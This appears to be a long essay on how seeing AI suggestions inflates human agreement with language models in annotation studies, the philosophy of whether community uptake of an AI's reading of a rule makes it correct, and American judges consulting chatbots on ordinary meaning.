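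In the control group, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. In the groups that saw its proposals, the crowd chose between 81% and 87%. That range covers all three ways of presenting the proposals, so naming the AI made little difference, unlike in the face experiment. All five workers chose a proposed label 8% of the time in the control group and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted it.

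Majority voting makes individual adoption look larger. If each worker has a 45% chance of choosing a proposed label, at least three out of five will choose it about 41% of the time. If the individual chance rises to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. These figures are close to what the experiment found. The rise from 45% to 70% would require workers to adopt slightly less than half of the suggestions they would otherwise have passed over. The calculation treats all labels as equally obvious, which they were not, but it suggests that a crowd's majority choices can change substantially without most of its members deferring.

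The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. A majority of the control group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while a majority of the plain-list group applied it to 19. A health department using the control group's labels would conclude that people rarely cited data as a reason for their vaccine decision. In the plain-list group's labels, data was as common a reason as wanting to get back to normal.

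Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the control group's labels and found an average F1 of 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The largest increase was for "Health education and support", where GPT-4 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

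Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Workers who saw suggestions took longer per quote, though partly because they had an extra question to answer. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group and reported more confidence in their answers.

A more serious objection is that the suggestions may have improved the labels. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion that reminds them of it would raise agreement with the AI by making their labels better. Schroeder and colleagues accept that moving towards the AI need not be bad, but point out that a researcher would have to show that the AI's understanding of each label is the better one. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which AI labels made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so people do not simply pick out the good suggestions. Grading GPT-4 against the labels of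 the group that saw Llama's suggestions could separate reminding from deferring. If the suggestions mostly reminded people of labels they had overlooked, GPT-4 should score about as well as it did with the group that saw its own suggestions.

Seeing one model's answers can also lead people to agree more with another model. Llama's F1 was 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. A worker who copies GPT-4 will therefore tend to agree more with Llama. So a developer can't solve the problem just by checking that raters have never used the system under test.

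### Experts and repeat annotators

Policy experts also agreed with an AI more when they could see its labels, though they probably have more stake in the answers than crowd workers do. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another while seeing GPT-4's labels. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for every transcript and every expert.

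These figures give a *u* of about one half in the formula. With only four experts and four transcripts, this estimate is rough, but it gives no sign that expertise protects people. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so an organisation that pays for expert time would have a strong reason to provide suggestions.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (2026), Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues had the same annotators label online comments about the housing market in two rounds. The annotators worked alone in the first and corrected a language model's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. Practice could explain some of the extra agreement, since everyone did the assisted round last. A difference in the comments is less likely to explain the change in the mix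 of labels, because the model's own labels did not shift in a similar way.

### Workers who consult an AI unasked

In these experiments, the researchers decided who saw the AI's answer. A developer who hires people online usually has less control. The survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly list undisclosed use of language models as a limitation of crowdsourced studies. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing questions as images and telling workers not to use AI. These measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it, so a developer may believe that *u* in the formula is zero when it isn't.

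*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a way to look for copying in answers that have already been collected. The method checks whether a worker's answers help predict other workers' answers once a language model's answers are known. If the worker copied the model, their answers add nothing to the prediction. The researchers tested the method with labels from five models, varying which model the simulated cheaters copied and which one was used for the check.

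The method can help identify people who did no work, but it can't show how often people would have agreed with the AI without seeing its answers. An honest worker who happens to agree with the AI on every case looks the same as one who copied every answer, and removing both would make measured agreement too low. Someone who has picked up a few of the AI's interpretations over months of use will also pass, as long as her other answers still provide some information independent of the AI's.

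### Tests for replacing human annotators

High agreement matters more when a researcher uses it to justify dropping people from the process. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal procedure for this decision. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled examples, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
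2. For each example, compare how well the AI and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Count how often the AI does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the AI.
4. Test whether the AI's rate is higher after subtracting an allowance from the annotator's rate, because people cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
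5. Repeat for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried their test on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. They also prove that, when the task is to pick a category, the ideal AI under their measure always gives the annotators' majority answer. They offer a modified version of the test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

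The test improves on picking a threshold for kappa, but it works only if the annotators haven't seen the AI's answers. If an AI gives the minority answer in each case and only 40% of people agree with it, it matches a randomly chosen person 40% of the time, while two people match each other 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). The AI therefore represents the group worse than its members do. If half of the dissenters then adopt its answer, 70% of people give that answer. The AI now matches them 70% of the time and they match each other only 58% of the time, so it looks like the better representative. Even without the allowance for cost, the AI scores higher than people do once more than half of them give its answer, which requires only slightly more than one in six of the dissenters to switch.

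The AI's answers can also depend on people's answers. Calderon and colleagues warn that some of their datasets are public, so the models may have trained on the human labels they were supposed to predict.

Nakamura and colleagues took more care than most to keep human judgments separate from those of the models. They took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models and the three authors, who are PhD students, classified the texts using the same written instructions. The authors worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases or consult outside information.

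On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the coders fell to 0.28, while the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders over recent models.

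This result would mean much less if the coders had seen the models' labels, because people who adopt an AI's labels can end up agreeing with it as much as they agree with each other. The coders hadn't seen them, so adoption can't explain the agreement on individual texts. But the coders and models all followed instructions that the researchers wrote with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, and this could have influenced both. The researchers checked and revised its drafts against the original papers, and they got similar results for three studies that had their own detailed instructions. A developer who lets an AI draft the definition of "vehicle" and then finds that people agree with the AI about vehicles should run a similar check.

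The study also recruited 165 crowd workers and disabled copying and pasting for them. They agreed with the human coders less than the models did, so it's unlikely that most of them were relying on a strong model, but this doesn't show how many used one occasionally.

### Leaving people out of the reference

He and colleagues avoid contaminated human labels by using language models instead. They measure a rule's ambiguity by asking five models whether a response complies with it and calculating the entropy of the answers. Entropy is zero when all five agree and, for a yes-or-no question, highest when they split three to two. The researchers tested 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of them, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit",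 that share was over 85%.

People can't inflate this measure by copying an AI's label, because they don't supply any labels. Developers can also use it to find, with little effort, which rules their own training process is likely to apply inconsistently. It indicates how people would divide over a rule only if the models disagree where people do. Nakamura and colleagues found some support for this. On a scale from 0 to 0.5, disagreement among their 13 models averaged about 0.08 on texts where the human coders were unanimous and about 0.24 where the coders split.

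But models can also agree with each other more than they do with people, as GPT-4 and Llama did on the New York quotes. The panel used by He and colleagues contains two models from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, so it is less varied than five separate readers would be. A rule could divide residents and still get a low ambiguity score. Researchers can discover this only by asking people, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend hand-coding a random sample as well as the texts on which models disagree.

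### Getting back to unexposed judgment

An unexposed judgment must come from someone who has neither seen the AI's label for the case, as the annotators had, nor absorbed its interpretations through earlier use. Most study designs remove only the first influence.

| Design | Removes the AI's answer on this case | Removes readings absorbed earlier |
|---|---|---|
| People answer before seeing the AI's answer | Yes | No |
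| A randomly chosen group works without AI | Yes | No |
| Records made before the AI was in use | Yes | Yes |
| Raters who rarely use AI | Only if they also work without it | Mostly |

Asking people for their own answers first takes little effort, and it shows how often each person switches after seeing the AI's answer. To limit the kind of drift seen in the face experiment, researchers can collect all the first answers before revealing any of the AI's.

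A random group that doesn't see the AI's answers also makes it possible to estimate *u*. If 60% of that group agree with the AI, and 80% agree in a group that saw its answers, then half of the dissenters adopted them. But randomisation spreads past chatbot use evenly across both groups. If 10 of the town's 40 dissenters had already picked up the AI's reading at home, agreement in the first group would be 70%, and the developer would mistake that for the level of agreement without any AI influence. To remove this influence, researchers would have to keep some people away from chatbots for months beforehand, and those people could still pick up the AI's reading from their neighbours.

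All four experts in Choi and colleagues' study had seen the model's labels before they labelled a transcript without assistance. Two had worked with the model's suggestions in an earlier stage of the project, and the other two labelled their assisted transcript first. The model may therefore have influenced the unassisted kappa of 0.44. If it did, the full effect of the suggestions was larger than the study measured.

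Old records avoid both kinds of exposure, but they go out of date and may be in a model's training data. The labels least influenced by AI are also the ones developers have had the longest time to train on.

People who rarely use AI can judge new cases, but they differ from everyone else in other ways. They are probably older, judging by the British survey, so if they disagree with the AI about e-scooters, their age may be the reason. They may also have seen the AI's interpretation in a search summary or heard it from a friend.

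Researchers could combine these designs by asking today's raters, working without AI, to label cases that people labelled before chatbots were common. If the new labels are closer to the AI's reading, and the shift is larger among frequent AI users than among rare users of the same age, earlier exposure to AI is a likely cause. If rare users have shifted just as far, ordinary change in the language is a more plausible explanation.

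Nakamura and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind for a different purpose, checking their own labels against the original annotators' labels on three tasks. Two of the original studies appeared in 2019 and 2022, so their annotators worked before chatbots were in wide use. The new coders showed no systematic sign of disagreeing more with the original annotators than with each other. But on the tasks from those two studies, the new coders' agreement with each other was low, with alphas of 0.41 and 0.27, so a moderate shift towards the AI's readings would have been hard to detect.

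## Can a reading become correct because people adopted it from an AI?

Control groups, old records and raters who rarely use AI can help show what people would have thought without it. A developer who uses them assumes that those views are the right ones to compare the AI with. But if the town's rule means whatever the town takes it to mean, and most residents now take e-scooters to be vehicles, then perhaps e-scooters are vehicles under the rule, even if residents got the idea from an AI.

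The argument runs as follows:

1. In an unsettled case, what a rule requires depends at least partly on what the community accepts.
2. The community comes to accept the AI's reading because the AI gave it.
3. The AI's reading therefore becomes correct.

If this happened in every unsettled case, a test that compared the AI's readings with the community's could never fail.

The argument above differs from the problem of inflated agreement, where 80% of people agree with a reading but 60% would have agreed anyway. Philosophers call such an argument constitutive, because people's acceptance is supposed to make the reading correct, not just provide evidence that it is. Similarly, if a newspaper columnist predicts that a share price will rise, and readers respond by buying the share and pushing the price up, the prediction has come true. Inflated agreement is more like a faulty screen that shows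 a higher price than anyone is paying, which only makes the prediction look right. A control group that had never heard of the chatbot would still split 60–40, but its answers might now be out of date.

Whether communities accept an AI's readings is a factual question, but the claim that their acceptance helps determine what a rule requires is philosophical. Much of the support for that claim comes from Wittgenstein.

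### What Wittgenstein's remarks support

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who orders a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher will say he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but he did not think of that step when he gave the order, and the pupil could misunderstand any further explanation too.

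Any short series of examples can be continued in more than one way. In *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) point out that the series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is to double each number, and with 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn. They also give a cubic formula that fits the first three numbers and makes the fourth 7,004. Similarly, a warden's past decisions about cars and prams fit more than one answer about e-scooters.

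Wittgenstein thought that people could still get a rule wrong. They learn rules through training and custom, he argued, and their grasp of a rule shows in what they call obeying it or breaking it in actual cases. Without such a practice, obeying a rule would be the same as thinking you were obeying it. He illustrates this with a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. Nothing could show the man that he had used the sign wrongly, so whatever seems right to him will be right. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here at all.

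These remarks give the constitutive argument some support, but less than it needs. When an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true, Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. He compares this with measurement. People could not measure anything unless their results were mostly consistent, but a table does not become two metres long because everyone says it is.

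The town's residents have this kind of background agreement. They all count cars as vehicles, and they know that speed and noise matter in deciding whether e-scooters count too, but colour doesn't. They can split 60–40 over e-scooters, or 80–20 after half the dissenters adopt the chatbot's answer, and still share that practice. So a change in the poll does not by itself change the rule. The practice changes when people teach the new reading, act on it and correct each other by it. If wardens turn scooters away, parents tell their children to get off at the gate and nobody argues, it becomes hard to claim that the rule still leaves the question open.

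### Can a whole community be wrong?

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke gave the community a larger role. *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (Wright, 1984) sets out the reasoning. A sceptic asks you to prove that by "green" you meant green yesterday, and not "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. You could not prove it even if you remembered everything you had ever said, done and thought. Everything you have called green so far fits both meanings. You might recall telling yourself how to use the word, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by those instructions too.

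On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker settles what she meant, but thinks people can still talk about meaning because they can compare their usage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, members of a community may say that a speaker means something by a word if they observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with theirs. Not everyone accepts that language needs a community, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* dates the dispute to 1954.

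On Kripke's account, a single resident can go wrong by departing from everyone else's usage, but it is less clear whether all the residents can go wrong by changing together. Wright had earlier argued that a shared practice provides only a "thinner" kind of correctness. On his view, if we want meanings that settle cases nobody has examined, the community is in the end no better off than the man with the diary. In 1984 he still found this framework useful, but wanted to put more stress on Wittgenstein's view that the community and the diarist are in different predicaments. One difference is presumably that members of a community can correct each other. Residents who all take their readings from one chatbot would lose much of this advantage.

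Kripke denied that the community's answer is correct by definition. His account describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus", and does not make the sum of 68 and 57 whatever most people say it is.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains a more general difficulty for attempts to reduce meaning to what people tend to say. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else. People can be disposed to use a word incorrectly, so the fact that they will use it in some way does not show that they should. Boghossian thinks the objection is more complicated than this, but he too ends up defending a view on which meaning does not depend on anyone's judgment. Adding more people doesn't obviously help, since a whole town can be disposed to make the same mistake.

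Some shared mistakes are easy to recognise. If a film crew left a hollow wooden model of a car in the park, every resident might call it a vehicle until someone looked inside. But if a chatbot convinced the whole town that delivery vans are not vehicles, either everyone would be wrong or the word would have acquired a new meaning there. Wittgenstein considers a similar case, in which everybody believes that twice two is five, and suggests that they might have a different calculus, or a technique that we would not call calculating. He adds that false moves in a game have to be exceptions, because if everyone made them, the game in which they were false would no longer exist.

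The e-scooter is different because neither answer was wrong before the chatbot gave its reading. If residents knew all about e-scooters and the park and then settled on one answer, it would be hard to say what mistake they were making. The constitutive argument is therefore most plausible for borderline cases. In a clear case such as the van, everyone could accept an AI's reading and it could still be wrong about the rule the town made.

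### Hart's scorer

Hart discussed a related problem about courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Some sceptics held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody within the legal system can overrule the highest court.

Hart compares this with a game whose players at first keep their own score and later appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, so in a sense the score is now whatever he says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and he has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts but the ruling is still wrong. Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. In that game the scorer cannot make a mistake, because his decision is the only standard for the score.

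People can adopt an AI's reading of a rule and still test whether later models read the rule correctly. Suppose a town accepts a chatbot's reading that its ban on vehicles covers e-scooters. The correct answer is now that scooters are banned, and next year's model can get the rule wrong by letting them in. The test becomes useless only if residents would also follow next year's model when it gave the opposite reading. In that case the town has in effect replaced its ban on vehicles with a rule that the chatbot decides what may enter. No AI can misread that rule, so agreement with the residents is no evidence of how well it reads.

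Hart thought an ordinary game could turn into scorer's discretion. Players can tolerate a few plainly wrong rulings, but if such rulings become frequent and the players keep accepting them, they are no longer playing cricket or baseball. He doesn't say how frequent the rulings must be.

He does mention a difference that would help to detect the change. In an ordinary game, a player who states the score is applying the scoring rule, just as the scorer does. In the game of scorer's discretion, she can only predict what the scorer will say. A researcher could ask a resident whether electric skateboards are vehicles and then show her the chatbot's answer. If she says that the chatbot has misread the rule, she is still applying the rule herself. If she treats her own answer as a bad guess about what the chatbot would say, the chatbot has become the scorer.

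A rule of the game makes the scorer's rulings final, but for now no by-law gives a chatbot such authority over the park. Baseball did give its cameras that authority, and rewrote the strike zone to suit them. Courts have more power than scorers, because later judges treat their decisions as precedents. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart describes courts as performing a "rule-producing function" at the margins of rules, while insisting that this falls short of scorer's discretion. So a judge who rules that an e-scooter is a vehicle may help to make it one in law. A chatbot's answer has no more standing than a player's opinion about the score unless residents, wardens or judges give it more.

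### Suitable people in suitable conditions

Anyone who claims that correctness depends on what people accept needs to specify which people, and in what circumstances. A concept is response-dependent if it applies to something exactly when suitable people in suitable conditions would judge that it does. Colour is the usual example. On this view, a jumper is red if people with normal eyesight would call it red in daylight. Wittgenstein comes close to this view when he remarks that people diagnosed as having normal colour vision generally agree about colours, and that this agreement is part of what a judgment of colour is.

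Because the definition includes conditions, everyone can be wrong. Under a red lamp, everyone in a room may call a white wall red, but the wall is still white. The conditions also have to be specific, because the definition would be empty if "suitable" just meant "likely to get the right answer".

If "vehicle" works like this in borderline cases, the suitable judges are presumably competent speakers who know what an e-scooter is and have thought about whether the rule covers it. Someone who adopts the chatbot's answer only because the chatbot gave it has not done that thinking. Similarly, a colour-blind man who calls his jumper red because his wife told him so may well be right, but his judgment is not one of those that make the jumper red. By this standard, the 20 residents who switched to the chatbot's answer do not help make it correct.

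It is different if the chatbot points out that e-scooters go at 25 kilometres an hour on a path full of toddlers, and a resident thinks about this and changes her mind. She has considered the case, perhaps more carefully than before. This is not strictly uptake, since she would have accepted the same point from a neighbour. But it is hard to distinguish from uptake in practice, because someone who mainly trusted the chatbot may still repeat the reason it gave.

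The difference also fades with time. A child who grows up hearing people call e-scooters vehicles will do the same without consulting anything, and she is a competent speaker thinking for herself. Everyone learns words from people who got them from somewhere else, so if her judgment doesn't count because her parents got theirs from a chatbot, few people's judgments would. The town could count only the judgment of people who lived there when it made the rule, but this would exclude every later change in the language, including those unrelated to AI. So a reading that was not correct when people first copied it could become correct a generation later, among people who don't know where it came from.

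Wright later adapted a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. Good judges call a table round because it is round. The reverse order is more plausible for jokes, which may be funny because suitable people find them funny. We can similarly ask whether residents accept that e-scooters are vehicles because this is right, or whether it is right because they accept it.

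Neither answer describes someone who accepts the reading because the chatbot gave it. The chatbot gave it because its training rewarded it for matching what people say. So if the residents' acceptance makes the reading right, the full explanation traces the new converts' acceptance to the chatbot, and the chatbot's answer to people who already held the view. Those people may have had good reasons, but the converts have added none, so their agreement is not independent support for the reading.

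### Purpose, intention and argument

Some people think a reading's correctness doesn't depend on whether people accept it. Fuller used the example of an army truck to suggest that a reader should ask what a rule is for. If the town banned vehicles to protect small children, then whether e-scooters defeat that purpose depends on how fast they go and how often they hit people. Others look to what the people who wrote the rule intended, which is a fact about the past that later opinions can't change. On both views, a chatbot could persuade the entire town to adopt a wrong reading without making it correct.

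These standards also leave gaps. Councillors who voted before e-scooters existed probably had no intentions about them. A purpose such as safety is itself open-textured, and residents may also ask the chatbot what counts as safe. Wittgenstein remarked that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", and this is true of a statement of the rule's purpose, which is one more text that people have to apply. Purpose and intention therefore limit how much acceptance matters, but do not make it irrelevant.

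Licato ties correctness to the best arguments, by which he means the least defeasible ones, those that leave the fewest and weakest openings for attack. He models the search for them on a court case, in which each side presents its strongest arguments, attacks the other side's and repairs its own. One argument for making an exception for the charity whose scooters exceed the noise limit by 0.1 decibels is that police would reasonably ignore a driver doing 75.1 miles an hour in a 75 zone. An argument against it is that exceptions make the rule harder to enforce consistently.

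Under Licato's standard, a community's usage has some influence but isn't decisive, because the ordinary meaning of words is only one type of argument on his list, alongside precedent, purpose and intention. If everyone in town began calling e-scooters vehicles, this would strengthen one argument for keeping them out, but other arguments could still outweigh it.

Licato also suspects that some answers do not exist until the people with a stake in them have considered the arguments. When the United States Supreme Court interprets an unclear term, he thinks it probably both discovers and creates the correct reading. He compares this with a preacher who makes a couple married by pronouncing them so, which a passer-by could not do by shouting the same words. Likewise, an interpretation may become correct only when "the proper authorities, under the proper circumstances" have evaluated it.

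Residents who pick up the chatbot's answer at home are more like the passer-by. A council that heard the case for the chatbot's reading, listened to objections and then voted would be more like the preacher. Its decision could make the reading correct even though the idea came from an AI. This account seems better than one that only counts how many people agree, because it explains why the way they came to agree matters.

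The loop can still affect Licato's proposal. He suggests that when the arguments on both sides are about equally strong and the dispute comes down to values, an AI may have to choose the reading that its main stakeholders would find most acceptable. If those people formed their views by asking an earlier model, the AI would choose that model's reading. The arguments are most likely to be evenly balanced in cases where the rule itself gives the least guidance.

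Licato also argues that an AI that gives its arguments is preferable to an equally accurate oracle that gives only answers. One reason is that people need to apply rules consistently. If the oracle lets one charity bring its scooters, a second charity can't tell whether it should get the same treatment. Residents who adopt bare answers from a chatbot have the same problem. They know that e-scooters are banned but not why, so they have to ask again about electric skateboards. The more often they have to ask, the closer they come to playing scorer's discretion.

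### Dictionaries, courts and elm trees

People took meanings from others long before chatbots existed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and many people who had never thought about the definition accepted it. Dictionaries also create a feedback loop, since editors record how people use words, readers follow the dictionary, and later editors record how those readers write. If words can still have correct uses under these conditions, it is not obvious why taking meanings from an AI would change that.

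This is a good reason to think that a second-hand reading can be correct, but it may not justify deferring to a chatbot about e-scooters. A botanist can examine a leaf and find that she was wrong about a tree. The astronomers had a recognised role and published their definition. A chatbot may have comparable knowledge when it tells a tenant how courts have treated worn carpets in deposit disputes, and people can check its answer against records of those cases. But if the e-scooter case is unsettled, the chatbot has no similar body of knowledge to draw on.

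Another possible difference is that so many people consult the same few models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for a reading. Polling ten residents who all asked the same chatbot is similar to Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. But a common source doesn't prevent a reading from becoming part of the practice. A popular dictionary is also a common source, and a supreme court exists partly to be one.

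Hidden influence is a more serious concern. Anyone can read a court's judgment or a dictionary entry and argue against it. A chatbot answers in private, may word its answers differently for each person, and can influence people more than they realise, as the dot experiment suggested. Meanings have often drifted without anyone noticing, so a hidden cause doesn't make the resulting reading incorrect. But hidden influence makes it harder for dissenters to object while the question is still open, and on Licato's account their objections are part of what makes an answer correct.

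Some philosophers would say the crucial difference between an AI and a judge or dictionary editor is that the AI cannot be held answerable for its readings. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in conversations with language models only the human side can enforce correctness or bear responsibility. On this view, a model makes no commitments that others can hold it to, and greater capability would not change this. A judge has to give reasons and may face an appeal, and a dictionary's editors can defend or withdraw an entry.

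But Fenoglio also holds that the practical standing of a model's output depends entirely on whether people take it up. This fits the constitutive argument quite well. Even if nobody can hold the model to a reading, the reading may gain standing once residents adopt it, because they can answer for it themselves. A resident who tells a neighbour to get off his scooter has to defend what she said if he objects. So whether the chatbot is answerable matters less than whether residents keep challenging each other and whether they accept "the chatbot said so" as a sufficient reply.

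Another reply is that a model has no independent authority because it only repeats what it learned from the community. This could also make its influence seem harmless. If the chatbot just repeats the town's majority view, adopting its answer mostly helps riders and wardens know how the rule will be read, which is useful when either answer would work.

The chatbot's training text comes mostly from people who have never seen the park, so it may give a reading that most residents would have rejected. Even when its reading matches the local majority's, a plain yes settles a question that the residents had left open. The chatbot could instead tell the resident that people disagree and give the main reasons on each side, much as a dictionary editor could list both senses of a word when usage is divided. She would then have to decide for herself, and her judgment would have a much better claim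 to count towards what the rule means.

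## What happens when judges ask chatbots what ordinary words mean?

A court's reading of a rule binds people whether or not it persuades them, so it matters where judges get that reading. Many American judges follow the ordinary-meaning rule, which means they read a law or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would, unless the text clearly uses a word in a technical sense. Under this rule, the standard is how people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at one hearing that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

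Judges mostly use dictionaries and their own sense of the language to decide what ordinary words mean, and they rarely poll the public. Critics complain that this approach lets judges pick whichever definition suits them. A chatbot was trained on far more writing than any judge could read, and it answers in seconds.

### The trampoline

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked a chatbot what "landscaping" means. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden "cap". His insurance policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. Newsom described his search for the word's meaning in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Losey (2024) reprinted the concurrence in full in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help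 Decide a Case*.

Newsom couldn't find a satisfactory definition of landscaping in the dictionaries. If landscaping had to involve plants, it would exclude walkways. A definition that required improving how a place looks would exclude sloping a yard away from the house to keep the basement dry, which he had once done himself and considered landscaping. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why.

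A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its broad definition covered both aesthetic and practical purposes, and its examples included paths, fences and water features. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT said it could be. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was given the same questions. It replied that a broad definition would include the trampoline and a narrow one would not, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

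Newsom printed both transcripts in an appendix. In the body of the opinion, he wrote that the details of Bard's answer weren't particularly important and that both models indicated the work might be landscaping. Both did, but Bard's answer was more informative because it made clear that the word's meaning is unsettled, which readers won't learn from the main text alone.

The agreement between the two definitions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia, which defines landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT and Bard both used the last eight words of that definition exactly. They probably learned this wording from Wikipedia or from pages that copy it, so all three definitions Newsom consulted may come from the same encyclopedia entry.

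The court decided the case on other grounds. Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom proposed that judges consider chatbots as one aid among several, and he rejected asking a chatbot what a word means and mechanically applying the answer. In hindsight, he thought the proper question was the general one about what "landscaping" means, and that the judge should decide whether the word applied to the trampoline. He also advised judges to vary the wording of their questions, query several models and report everything they asked.

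### The gun

Newsom followed some of this advice later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the length of his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. The court held that he had, because its earlier decisions required that answer. Newsom agreed that those decisions were binding but thought they were wrong.

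Ordinary dictionaries don't define the phrase as a whole. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device, so pointing a gun at someone would not be enough.

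Newsom came to see the variation as a good sign, since people also vary in how they use words. But the variation in a chatbot's answers depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next word. Lowering it makes the answers more alike, even though people still speak the same way. So thirty answers from three chatbots aren't comparable to answers from thirty people.

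### Other courts

In *Ross*, a later case, the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries about whether it is common knowledge that a hot car is dangerous (Arbel and Hoffman 2026, *Generative Gap Filling*). A concurring judge discussed the risks to courts of using AI. The judges were asking what people know, though, rather than what a word means.

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have used chatbots to interpret the law. Published opinions probably understate how often this happens, because a judge who consults a chatbot privately need not mention it. In one American dispute, the losing party challenged an arbitrator's decision, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to write parts of it. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without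 ruling on the allegation.

### Asking again in different words

If judges use a chatbot to learn how people use a word, its answer shouldn't depend on trivial features of the question. The legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. According to Waldon and colleagues, it answered with a plain yes 68 times, said 18 times that the trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be if certain conditions held.

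Someone who asks once therefore has about a two-in-three chance of getting an answer without qualifications. Ten separate queries, as in *Deleon*, would all produce a plain yes only about 2% of the time (0.68 to the tenth power). Repeating the question is an easy and fairly effective way to discover that a word's meaning is unsettled, provided the judge reports the minority answers.

It doesn't help if the wording of the question pushes every answer the same way. Waldon and colleagues asked a small open model, Ministral, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered that it could be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, the model answered that it typically isn't.

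For "physically restrained", the researchers replaced Newsom's question with one about what "kinds of meanings" people associate with the phrase, and the answer then included feeling held back emotionally. This second reversal is less convincing, because they had requested several meanings and most of the ones the model listed still involved physical force. They collected one answer to each question and present the exercise as evidence that such manipulation is possible, not as a measure of how common it is.

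Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, such as one about whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". For each scenario, an average of about 30 American English speakers had said whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 14 open models and GPT-4, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

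Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. With the plainest wording, three models each gave a single answer to all 138 scenarios, which suggests that they weren't responding to the facts.

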